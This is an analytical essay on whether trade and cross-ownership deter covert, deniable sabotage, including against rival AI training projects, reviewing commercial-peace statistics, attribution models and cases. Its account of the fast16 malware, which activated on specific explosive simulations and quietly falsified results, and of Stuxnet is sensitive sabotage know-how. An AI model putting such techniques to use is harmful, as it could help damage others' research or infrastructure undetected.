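# Whether economic interdependence deters covert and deniable sabotage as well as open war

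## What covert sabotage is, and what economic ties are said to prevent

Two countries are economically interdependent when both would lose something by breaking off their trade, investment and supply chains. The claim that such ties make war less likely is called the commercial peace. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce softens manners, Kant expected in 1795 that the spirit of commerce would sooner or later take hold of every nation, and Norman Angell held on the eve of the First World War that conflict between great powers had become too costly to pursue. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a 2026 essay from a Washington research institute, reports that when trade between two countries doubles, the probability of militarised conflict between them falls by roughly 30 percent. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached that estimate in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*,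 using data from 1962 to 2014. They relied on the spread of cheap air transport, which brought some pairs of countries much closer together than others for non-political reasons. The effect may not be general. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found it between pairs of democracies but found it weaker elsewhere, so it may not apply as strongly to the United States and China.

Both studies count military force. The standard unit in this field is the militarised interstate dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force by one state against another. A government that secretly corrupts a rival's computers will not normally appear in such data.

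### From trade to shares in AI companies

A newer argument applies the logic of the commercial peace to artificial intelligence. A government that fears losing a race for advanced AI might try to damage the other side's projects, for instance by secretly spoiling a model's training. (Some strategists would use that threat as a deterrent, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.) The hope is that rivals who trade heavily and own parts of each other's AI industries would refrain, because they would be damaging something of their own.

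The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) develops the ownership half of this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work. Bostrom would encourage investors everywhere, including the governments of rival powers, to buy shares in the companies building it, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. A rival expecting profits and some votes from its shares would have less reason for what he calls "desperate acts of sabotage". But he acknowledges that rival states may run their own AGI projects even while they hold large stakes in American ones, and for now he expects shareholding to reduce the urgency or scale of their own projects only slightly. In his main example, the investment also goes only one way, with foreigners buying shares in an American company.

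Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to share the technology itself. They argue that midway through a race, the country that is behind has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the lead becomes permanent, and that this incentive disappears if both countries have the same best model. A dividend would not remove the incentive, because a country could grow rich from its shares and still fall behind militarily. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list equity among the options for spreading the gains from AI, and name making the race less dangerous as one possible motive. They also warn that some kinds of sharing could make the competition worse.

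Nobody has yet tried cross-ownership between the two leading powers. According to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026), the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other American labs, while a Chinese state fund was finalising talks to invest in the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each government was considering stakes in its own country's companies. Any evidence that economic ties restrain sabotage therefore has to come from ordinary trade and investment, and mostly from outside AI.

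### Covert action, deniability and attribution

American law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged (DeVine 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a paper for the US Congress). The definition excludes traditional military activity and activity whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. In a clandestine operation the act itself is secret, while a covert operation, such as setting fire to a warehouse, may be in plain view as long as the sponsor stays hidden.

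The distinction between sabotage and spying is older than the statute. US National Security Council directive 10/2 of 1948, as quoted by Today in Civil Liberties History, listed sabotage and demolition among covert operations and excluded both espionage and armed conflict by recognised military forces. Sabotage here means deliberately damaging, degrading or delaying a rival's project or infrastructure, as distinct from copying its secrets. It is covert whenever the government behind it intends to hide its role or be able to deny it, whichever agency does the work. The American exception for military units doesn't matter here, because it determines which congressional committee hears about an operation and has no bearing on whether trade would deter it.

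Deniability is a matter of degree. In *Grey is the new black*, the historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018) distinguish between whether a sponsor's role is apparent and whether the sponsor acknowledges it, which most definitions conflate. An operation is deniable in the classic sense when the sponsor's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. In many operations that governments regarded as successes, the role was apparent but never acknowledged. By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. Britain's role in an untraceable operation would at best go unsuspected and at worst be impossible to prove. A deniable operation could leave respectable evidence of British involvement, as long as ministers still found it politically feasible to deny complicity in the House of Commons or at the United Nations.

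A victim that knows who is responsible may let the matter pass. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about Britain's secret operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s to send the people running them a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich attribute such restraint to both sides' interest in pretending that an operation is secret, because an open accusation brings pressure to escalate. Syria knew about Israel's 2007 air strike on its suspected nuclear reactor, yet Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018 and Syria did not retaliate.

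Attribution is establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Acting on it is the harder part. An intelligence agency can be sure who was responsible but unwilling to risk publishing its evidence, and a government with publishable evidence can still decide that using it is not worth a trade war. An attacker can lose in two ways. The damage may spread to its own economy or holdings, whoever gets the blame (a direct loss), or the victim may identify it and cut off trade or investment (a reprisal loss). Only the reprisal loss depends on attribution. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, accordingly argued that difficulty with attribution does not hinder deterrence by "entanglement", his term for interdependence that makes a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim.

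### Theft, spying, pre-positioning and sabotage

Discussions of state hacking often group very different acts together. American University's *William Akoto, Unpacking state-sponsored cyber conflict*, summarises a framework that covers the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and Chinese espionage for economic and military advantage. Such a framework is too broad for examining which of these acts trade restrains, though it may suit a general theory of intelligence rivalry.

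Cyber espionage means breaking into computers to take information. It is commercial theft when the aim is to help companies compete. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking several US firms, and alleged that they took designs for a nuclear power plant's pipework from Westinghouse. Political or military spying uses the same techniques to inform a government. The standard example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. The intruders took the records of more than 21 million people, and American officials pointed to China.

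Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems to be able to disrupt them later. In February 2024, US agencies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had done this in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators.

A program called fast16 is an example of covert sabotage, designed to slow a technical project without anyone noticing. According to Kim Zetter's article in Zero Day, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the code dates from 2005 and targeted at least two commercial packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, that engineers use to simulate explosions. It stayed idle unless someone was simulating a high-explosive detonation with one of three mathematical models. When the simulated uranium core reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, fast16 began replacing the true figures with false ones,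 making a design that might have worked appear to fail. The physicist David Albright thinks a change of 1 to 5 percent would have been enough to mislead the engineers without looking odd. Anyone who tried another machine got the same wrong answer because the program had spread across the internal network. Albright and other nuclear experts are confident that the target was Iran. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the program, though the evidence points to the United States, Israel or an ally.

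The four kinds of attacker want different things from their victim. A thief needs the victim's project to go well, at least until there is something worth copying. A spy wants the target to carry on as usual, and a state that has pre-positioned itself wants its access to remain undisturbed until a crisis. A saboteur wants the project to fail. So if a country stops stealing from a trading partner, that may be no evidence of how willing it is to sabotage what it used to steal. Theft and sabotage can even be substitutes. A state that can copy a rival's AI models has a reason to leave the rival's laboratory standing, but it loses that reason once better security locks it out. Persistent theft also doesn't prove that trade fails to restrain sabotage, because trade can encourage theft by giving the thief access to the victim's market, where it can sell the copies.

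In practice, spying and sabotage share tools. The makers of fast16 added support for different versions of LS-DYNA out of order, apparently following whatever the engineers were using at the time, and researchers at the security firm Symantec suspect they were working from a stream of intelligence. Spying of that sort prepares for sabotage. Finding a spy in a network is therefore good evidence that a state could do damage there, but much weaker evidence that it intends to.

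### What would count as restraint

To credit trade with restraint, one would want evidence that a state had the means and a motive to sabotage a trading partner, that it held back, and that the economic cost was the reason. Minutes of a meeting at which officials rejected an operation on those grounds would be close to ideal. Without such records, one could look for sabotage that becomes rarer as two countries' ties grow and more common as they loosen, while hostility and capability stay about the same. An absence of known attacks is much weaker evidence, because the state may have lacked a motive, feared military retaliation, or faced good defences.

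It may also have attacked without being caught. The name fast16 first surfaced in 2017, in a leaked tool of the US National Security Agency, twelve years after the code was compiled. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne found a sample in 2019, but he and a colleague did not work out what it did until 2026, with the help of AI. It is unclear whether the victims ever found it. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, stayed hidden for three years and was discovered only after it spread to outside machines and made them crash. Iran was not a major trading partner of the likely attackers, so neither case tests the effect of trade, but both show that successful sabotage can stay out of the record for years.

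Cormac and Aldrich are more sceptical about secrecy, and point out that covert action often leaves a trail. But the operations they rely on most are paramilitary, some with "secret armies" of as many as 40,000 people, which are harder to hide than a few files on an engineer's computer. They also accept that some operations have never come to light.

Unreported cases would distort comparisons less if they were missing at the same rate everywhere, but there is reason to doubt that they are. Suppose a state carries out ten acts of sabotage against a country with which it barely trades, and five become public. Suppose it also carries out ten against a major trading partner. It takes greater care with these because exposure would do it more harm, and the victim conceals some of what it finds to protect the relationship, so only two become public. Known sabotage is 60 percent lower against the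 trading partner, even though the attacker carried out the same number of acts. The bias could run the other way if close commercial ties lead to more shared software and more security firms examining it.

The absence of publicly known sabotage is fair evidence against a large campaign but weak evidence against a few well-chosen acts. If each operation had a one-in-ten chance of surfacing within a decade, independently of the others, at least one operation in a campaign of twenty would surface about 88 percent of the time. A single operation would stay hidden nine times in ten.

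Most of the available evidence bears only indirectly on the question. Theory can identify the losses a hidden attacker would face, but not how heavily a government would weigh them against falling behind in AI. Statistical studies of trade and war have the best methods, but they measure war rather than covert sabotage. Statistics on state hacking are more relevant, but they cover only discovered acts, many of them espionage. The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial hacking tests whether an economic threat can curb theft. The US–China record since 2018 adds evidence on pre-positioning, though from a period when the two governments were loosening their economic ties. Known cases of sabotage between trading partners can refute the idea that trade rules it out, but they cannot show how many other attacks trade prevented. Hostile acts against AI projects are the most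 direct evidence, but they are also the hardest to find.

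## Theory: how trade could deter an attack whose author is hidden

### Lost trade as the price of conflict

The simplest explanation of the commercial peace is that fighting interrupts trade, and governments do not want to lose the gains from it, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that this explanation fails once two governments can bargain, because each will exploit the other's reluctance to fight.

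Gartzke and colleagues give an example in which two states, A and B, divide $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting costs A $20, and it costs B between $0 and $40, an amount only B knows. A makes one offer, which B can accept or fight over. Without trade, A offers $30. B accepts if fighting would cost it at least $20, so the two go to war half the time. If peace also preserves trade worth $10 to each side, B will settle for $10 less, so A cuts its offer to $20. B rejects the new offer in the same half of cases, so war is as likely as before.

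Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in this argument, and their arithmetic is correct. A would also lose $10 of trade, which gives it a reason not to push B too hard. Even without trade, A does best by offering $40 rather than $30, which brings it $52.50 on average instead of $50, and war breaks out a quarter of the time. With trade, $40 is still A's best offer, but B accepts it whatever its war costs, so there is no war. In their general version, each side's war costs lie between 0 and 1, and trade lowers the probability of war from (1 − c)/2 to (1 − c − b₁ − b₂)/2, where c is A's cost of fighting and b₁ and b₂ are the gains from trade that A and B would lose.

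Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, pointed out that trade makes both the challenger and the target less willing to fight. A challenger that expects the target to make concessions has more reason to start a dispute, so trade could make disputes either more or less likely.

In all of these models war ends trade automatically, whereas after hidden sabotage trade continues unless the victim discovers the damage, works out who did it and decides to respond. The attacker therefore faces only a chance of losing the trade. But secrecy also prevents bargaining, because a saboteur makes no demand and the victim cannot adjust an offer to head off an attack it does not know is coming. The objection of Gartzke and colleagues therefore applies only weakly to sabotage, even if it holds for war. Morrow's objection applies more strongly, since a victim that would make concessions to protect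 its trade will probably also hesitate to punish an attacker.

### Economic ties as a way of showing resolve

Gartzke and colleagues preferred a different explanation of the commercial peace. They argued that states fight largely because they cannot tell how determined the other side is. Every government claims to be resolute, so its rivals learn nothing from the claim. A government that damages a valuable economic tie, and accepts some of the loss itself, gives better evidence of its resolve, and the two sides can then settle without fighting. States with no such ties have fewer ways to prove their resolve short of force.

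They give two historical examples. In 1911 France sent troops to the Moroccan capital, Germany demanded compensation, and talks broke down. French and British withdrawals from German banks then caused a financial crisis that threatened the German currency's link to gold, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to its reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

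A signal of this kind works only if the other side can identify the sender. The pressure on the pound worked because London knew that Washington was behind it and what would make it stop. Deniable attacks can sometimes send a message too. Nye notes that attackers may leave clues on purpose while keeping up a fiction of deniability, and he wonders whether the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was meant to remind the country how vulnerable it was. But a program like fast16, whose makers meant it to go unnoticed, cannot work as a warning.

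Signalling also addresses the wrong problem, because it prevents fights that neither side would want if each knew how determined the other was. A state that sabotages a weapons programme usually wants to delay it, and learning that its rival is determined to finish may strengthen that motive. Open economic pressure could still help indirectly by settling the quarrel behind the sabotage, but it could also become part of a more hostile relationship. Gartzke and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo that pairs of liberal states have fewer militarised conflicts but more non-militarised ones.

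The theory of reprisal also applies to investors, who demand higher returns or move their money when political risk rises, without waiting for a government to impose sanctions. A state that sabotaged a trading partner might therefore lose investment even if the victim's government preferred not to retaliate, but only if investors learned of the sabotage.

### Damage that comes back to the attacker

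Entanglement, in Nye's sense, can deter an attacker even if nobody would ever identify it. If a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid badly damaged the American economy, China would lose customers whether or not anyone in Washington knew who was responsible. Nye adds that some of this interdependence is general, in that a government whose economy and political standing rely on the internet has an interest in not disrupting it, whichever country it is quarrelling with.

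His best example of a government acting on such considerations is from 2009. Angered by American arms sales to Taiwan, the Chinese army wanted the government to retaliate by selling part of its dollar reserves. The central bank objected that China itself would lose heavily, and its view prevailed. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders weigh such losses. It is also an unusually favourable case, because China would have been selling its own assets and could not have avoided the loss, and the institution best placed to estimate that loss took part in the argument.

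Sabotage gives the attacker more control over blowback. Nye concedes that precise attacks on minor economic targets might cause little direct blowback if nobody retaliates, and that entanglement does little to restrain a country as isolated as North Korea. He quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden, who worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Even a state with extensive economic ties can reduce its exposure by choosing its target carefully. Stuxnet infected computers worldwide, but its makers configured it to do damage only in conditions matching those at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

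### A condition for when an attack pays

The losses that survive secrecy fit into a simple condition. An attack pays when

B > s·D + a·r·T

B is the benefit to the attacker, D is the economic damage the attack does, and s is the share of that damage that falls on the attacker, so the direct loss is s·D. The victim attributes the attack with probability a and then cuts economic ties with probability r. Those ties are worth T to the attacker, so the expected reprisal loss is a·r·T. The condition leaves out military retaliation and counter-hacking, which may also deter an attack but are not effects of trade.

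The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real operation. They are based on damage of 20 and ties worth 100.

| Case | Benefit (B) | Direct loss (s·D) | Reprisal loss (a·r·T) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open war, a and r near 1 | 10 | not counted | about 100 | No |
| Hidden attack, s = 0.05, a = 0.5, r = 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Same, but s = 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | No |
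| Same, with s = 0.3 and a larger benefit | 50 | 6 | 5 | Yes |

Open war costs the attacker about 100 in trade alone, ten times what it would gain. The hidden attack has an expected cost of only 6, because the victim has an even chance of identifying the attacker and would then cut ties only one time in ten. Raising the share of the damage that the attacker bears (s) from 5 to 30 percent raises its expected cost to 11, just enough to deter it. Doubling the chance that the victim cuts ties after identifying the attacker (r) to 0.2, while leaving s at 0.05, would give the same total.

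When the benefit rises to 50, no plausible amount of entanglement would deter the attack. Even an attacker that bore all the damage would lose only 20 directly and 5 in expected reprisals. With s at 0.3, the threat of lost trade would deter the attacker only if the combined chance of attribution and reprisal, a·r, rose from 5 percent to at least 44 percent. A benefit this large is most likely when the attacker wants to stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models such a situation, in which a state facing a rising rival can accept the rise, go to war before it is complete, or slow it with low-level attacks, called "hassling". The rival does not know how good the other state is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking an attack. Schram finds that a greater ability to hassle can lead the rising state to respond in ways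 that make outcomes worse.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the attack. In the third row, the attacker gains 10 by doing damage of 20, or 0.5 per unit of damage, and bears a direct loss of 0.3 per unit. If it doubles the attack, the benefit rises to 20 and the direct loss to 12. With the reprisal loss still at 5, the benefit exceeds the total loss of 17. A direct loss that deters small sabotage may therefore fail to deter a larger operation if the attacker gains more than it loses from each unit of damage. This effect is limited because the victim is more likely to notice a large attack and respond to it, so a and r should rise with D.

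### Why more trade may not bring more deterrence

Under this condition, doubling trade doubles the expected reprisal loss only if the victim remains equally willing to respond. But the victim also has trade to lose, which may make it less willing. Nye reports that some American companies, worried about reprisals, calculated that it was cheaper to absorb the theft of their intellectual property. Trade officials also resist bringing security disputes into negotiations that are already difficult. Suppose that T rises from 100 to 200 and r falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected reprisal loss is still 5, so the extra trade has added no deterrence. If r fell below 0.05, the extra trade would weaken deterrence.

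A victim can also respond without cutting all its ties. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) used survey experiments to test how cadets at the US Military Academy reacted to deniable cyber operations and attacks through proxy groups. Compared with attacks that the sponsor could not deny, deniable ones made the cadets more likely to favour escalation, meaning a response more intense than the original attack, but the responses they favoured were milder overall. Both findings can hold because deniable attacks start from a lower level, so a response can exceed the attack and still be mild.

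The experiments do not measure r directly, because the subjects were cadets choosing among uses of force, rather than trade ministers deciding whether to cut trade. They do suggest that a single probability of cutting all ties is too crude a description of the victim's response. If the victim would respond 40 percent of the time but would cut only a fifth of the trade, the expected loss in the example is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20, or 4. That is slightly less than the expected loss from a rare but complete break. Sukin and Hedgecock suggest that a victim that is sure who attacked it, as Nasser was, may also hold back because the attacker's denials can make retaliation look unjustified to others. In that case a would be high and r low, so better forensic work would do little to deter an attack.

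Different parts of a government may also weigh an attack differently. Nye observes that cyber units in the Chinese army may assess its costs and risks differently from officials responsible for the economy, just as Iran's Revolutionary Guards may see risks differently from its foreign ministry. An intelligence service that plans an operation gets the credit if it succeeds, while exporters suffer most of the reprisal. If the service gives losses to companies half their true weight, the cost of 11 in the third row counts as 5.5, and the attack is worthwhile again. In 2009 the central bank could object because the proposal involved assets it managed. Secrecy may prevent such objections, because the fewer officials who know about an operation, the less likely it is that one of them represents trade interests.

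Dependence can also give a state a reason to attack. Trade between the United States and Japan did not prevent the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Nye attributes the attack partly to the American embargo, which restricted exports Japan relied on and led its leaders to fear strangulation unless they took a great risk. In the condition, an embargo raises B, because the attacker now hopes to escape its dependence, and lowers T, because much of the trade has already gone. If the attacker in the third row expected to lose 80 of its 100 in trade whatever it did, its expected loss from reprisal would be only 1. Adding the direct loss of 6 would bring the total to 7, and it would attack. Trade deters a state when the state expects to keep it by behaving well, so economic pressure deters best before the victim has used it.

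### When the victim has more than one suspect

The condition treats *a* as fixed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that *a* depends partly on what other countries are doing. In the paper's model, one defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to strike. The defender sees ambiguous evidence and decides whom to punish. It gains from punishing the right country and loses from punishing the wrong one, so it acts only when it is confident enough.

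A defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. While Stuxnet was damaging their centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for its own Michigan branch. In 1998 the Pentagon first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

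A potential attacker in this model weighs the benefit of attacking against how much attacking raises its chance of punishment, so the reprisal term should count only that increase. A state that is often blamed for attacks it did not make therefore has less to lose by attacking. In the example, a·r is 0.05, so the expected reprisal loss is 5. If the state already faced a 2 percent chance of losing the trade through false alarms or other countries' attacks, attacking would add only 3 percentage points, and the expected loss would be 3.

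A country is also less likely to be punished for an attack when other suspects attack more often. Suppose the evidence from an attack fits country A three times as well as country B. If the two attack equally often, the probability that A is guilty is 75 percent. If B starts attacking twice as often, the same evidence makes that probability only 60 percent. A victim that requires 70 percent confidence would punish A in the first case but not in the second, so A can attack more freely too. States sometimes exploit the presence of other suspects. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already a plausible suspect. Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral". The risk of reprisal between two countries therefore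 depends only partly on how much they trade, and a third country's hacking can reduce that risk even if their trade stays the same.

Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence. In Baliga and colleagues' model, detecting more attacks overall strengthens it, as does reducing false alarms, but demanding too much certainty can weaken it. For example, a victim might retaliate whenever its evidence is moderately strong. If better forensics then splits those cases into conclusive and doubtful ones, the victim lets the doubtful ones pass, including some in which it would have punished the guilty country. Promising in advance to retaliate can limit this problem, but they do not recommend retaliating harder after every attack. They would focus on the countries that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to a slightly greater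 threat. A country with a lot of trade at stake might well belong to that group.

Their results do not fully apply to economic reprisals. To study attribution separately from the older problem of making threats credible, Baliga and colleagues assume that punishing a guilty attacker benefits the defender. But cutting off a major trading partner often hurts the country that does it, which makes the threat less credible. Baliga and colleagues also find that gaining a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, whereas a new option more destructive than all existing ones always strengthens it. Limited sanctions are easier to carry out than a general trade cut, but they may weaken deterrence if they replace a response the attacker would have feared more.

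Threats also have to persuade the attacker that the victim can hurt it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter attacks by sending imperfect signals about its ability to retaliate, even when it cannot reliably identify the attacker. Economic reprisal has an advantage over a secret cyber weapon because the attacker can see the victim's economic leverage in public trade statistics. The attacker instead doubts whether the victim is willing to use that leverage.

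### Deterring war may move the conflict elsewhere

Trade that prevents war could fail to prevent sabotage, or even encourage it. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, argue that when deterrence works in one respect, challengers have an incentive to "design around" it. Germany, unable to match the Royal Navy on the surface, turned to submarines. During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided direct war with each other but competed through irregular proxy forces, among other means. Hostile acts that fall short of war are usually called the grey zone, which includes sabotage, propaganda, proxy forces and harassment at sea.

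*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) argues that grey-zone attacks, which many officials treat as failures of deterrence, can be signs of its success, because a challenger may limit its aggression for fear that the other side would escalate. *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) described capable states as "pulling-their-punches". The deterrent in this argument is the threat of escalation rather than the loss of trade. Maass (2025) lists economic interdependence alongside nuclear deterrence among the reasons why a state that wants to change the existing order might prefer the grey zone to war.

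To apply the condition, again with invented numbers, suppose a state values victory in an open war at 60 and expects 20 in military losses plus the loss of all its trade. It could instead carry out the hidden attack from the second row of the table. If its trade is worth 20, war leaves it 20 better off and the hidden attack only 8, so it chooses war. If its trade is worth 100, war would leave it 60 worse off but the hidden attack still yields a gain of 4, so it chooses sabotage. At 200, the hidden attack no longer yields a gain, provided the victim is still as willing to cut ties as before. On these assumptions, sabotage is most attractive at moderate levels of trade, and it remains attractive at high levels if the victim becomes less willing to cut ties as its own stake in the trade grows.

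Trade does not necessarily displace conflict from war into sabotage. A state may sabotage a rival simply because sabotage is cheap and effective, without ever having seriously considered war. More trade would not push such a state towards sabotage, and might restrain it. An observer who sees two large trading partners hacking each other without fighting cannot tell whether trade diverted them from war or they never seriously considered it. Statistical work such as that of Feng and colleagues cannot settle this either, because it counts only military conflict. Conflict may also escalate beyond the grey zone. In a Lawfare article written during a Russian military build-up against Ukraine, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues argued that Russia's covert methods had often been ineffective, and that the build-up showed their limits.

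### Nye's reply to the sceptics

Nye's best argument that even a clever saboteur may hurt itself is that saboteurs know less than they think. They may not understand how the parts of a complicated computer network connect, and test versions do not fully reproduce the real system, so an attack designed to stay small may spread. Suppose the hidden attack in the second row has a one-in-ten chance of getting out of control and doing damage of 200, with 30 percent of it falling on the attacker. The attacker's expected direct loss rises from 1 to 6.9. Adding the expected reprisal loss of 5 brings the total to 11.9, which is more than the attack is worth. An attacker that cares about its own economy would have to consider the risk of the attack spreading even if it were certain it would never be caught.

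An attacking government can't be certain that its role will stay hidden. Investigators can draw on spies and intercepted communications as well as traces in the code, and Nye points out that a government that denies an attack never knows how convincing its deception was. Countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have another reason for restraint, because an operation that stays hidden this year may be exposed later and damage a relationship that is still valuable.

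He doesn't accept the First World War as proof that economic ties fail, because most European leaders expected a short war with limited costs. He doubts that the emperors would have fought if they had foreseen losing their thrones. Miscalculation can defeat any form of deterrence, including nuclear deterrence, and an occasional failure doesn't show that leaders ignore what they stand to lose. He also sets a modest standard for success. Governments deter crime without preventing all of it, and he advises them to concentrate on deterring the most important attacks. By that standard, a rival that gives up attacking power grids and turns to minor intrusions has been at least partly deterred.

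This reply is strong where both countries rely on the system under attack, such as banking or the internet. It is weaker for a program like fast16, tailored to the work of a single laboratory. Such an attack is unlikely to disrupt the wider economy, and it may matter more than a blackout if it delays a decisive technology. The attacker would face a direct loss only if it owned shares in the laboratory or relied on what the laboratory produced, and precise targeting would not reduce that loss.

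## Statistical studies of trade and open military conflict

Most statistical work on the commercial peace uses the same design. Each observation is a pair of countries in a single year, such as France and Germany in 1900. The researcher records how much the two countries depend on their trade with each other, whether they had a militarised interstate dispute that year, and other factors that could affect both trade and disputes, such as distance, a shared border, alliances and relative power. A regression then estimates how the chance of a dispute differs between pairs that trade more and otherwise similar pairs that trade less.

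The best-known results come from the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett, whose *Causes of Peace* (2001) covers nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. They divide the trade between two countries by each one's GDP and use the lower of the two ratios, because the less dependent country has less to lose by starting a fight. They report that when both countries depend heavily on their trade with each other, the yearly probability of a dispute is 43 percent lower than for a typical pair. The corresponding figures are 33 percent for democracy and 24 percent for shared membership of international organisations. They also cite an independent check by Bennett and Stam, who found a significant effect of trade in nine of twelve tests.

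Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, lacked trade or GDP figures for most pairs of states that fought in the Korean and Vietnam wars, and for most Arab–Israeli pairs. Most of the missing pairs joined a democracy and an autocracy that fought each other and did not trade, so they expect the omission to make trade look less pacifying than it is.

### Different measures, different answers

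Katherine Barbieri found in *Economic Interdependence* (1996) that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely, the opposite of Oneal and Russett's conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade as a share of GDP. Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000 and total trade of 50, half of it with one partner. Trade with that partner is 50 percent of the country's trade but 2.5 percent of its GDP. A second country with the same GDP might trade 600 in total and 60 with its partner, which is 10 percent of its trade but 6 percent of its GDP. The first country is more dependent by Barbieri's measure, and the second is more dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

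Russett and Oneal (1999) re-examined the question in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data from 1950 to 1992, and still found that trade reduces conflict. In a literature review, *How the Power of Business Affects the Commercial Peace*, Kellogg (2017) reports that most scholars now attribute the contrary findings to how researchers built their variables. Trade as a share of GDP seems the better measure of what a country would lose, since a country that trades very little would lose little even if half its trade ended.

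How trade is measured still matters a great deal. *Interdependence*, a chapter of online course notes, works through an example covering 1870 to 2010. Pairs of countries with more total trade had more disputes, but the country that depended more on the trade was less likely to start one. The exercise is not meant to be rigorous. It counts missing trade figures as zero and controls for little besides distance and the time since the last dispute, so the link between total trade and disputes may only mean that large, powerful countries have more of both.

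Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that markets promote peace but that trade contributes little to the effect. He emphasised open capital markets, which let governments show their resolve without fighting, and economic development, which makes territory less worth seizing. Kellogg lists his work among the studies that found no substantive effect of trade itself. Neither of his factors applies easily to a secret attack on a technology project. Signalling resolve requires a known sender, whereas a secret attacker hides its identity, and a government with no interest in its rival's territory may still want to slow its rival's research.

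Dale Copeland's "Economic Interdependence and War" (1996) argues that whether trade deters war depends on the future trade that leaders expect. A dependent state that expects its trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose it may fight before it grows weaker, as Japan did in 1941. If Copeland is right, a regression of conflict on current trade averages together two groups of heavily trading pairs of states that behave in opposite ways. The United States and China could move from one group to the other with little change in their trade, because leaders may expect new export controls well before trade falls.

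Using data on the size of the private sector and case studies of Colombia and Venezuela and of China and Japan, Kellogg argues that trade restrains governments only if business has real influence over policy in both countries. Secrecy would weaken this restraint, since companies cannot lobby against an operation they don't know about.

### Whether peace causes trade

Companies avoid places where they expect fighting, and governments restrict trade with their enemies. Peaceful pairs of countries would therefore trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict.

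One way to separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade is to look at the order of events. Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade between two countries helps predict their disputes after controlling for their past disputes. They found that it does, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. They also cite work by Soo Yeon Kim on 1950 to 1985, which estimated both effects at once and found that trade affects conflict more than conflict affects trade. But timing is imperfect evidence of cause, because if exporters expect a dispute and pull out a year early, trade will fall before the dispute without having caused it.

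Nathaniel Beck and colleagues had raised a related problem in 1998. When they controlled for the number of years since a pair's last dispute, the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant. Oneal and Russett object that trade recovers gradually after a dispute as confidence returns, so the years of peace partly measure trade, and controlling for them removes some of trade's effect. They are right, but trade would recover the same way if peace were causing the trade. They also reply that results from longer periods and different models survive the control.

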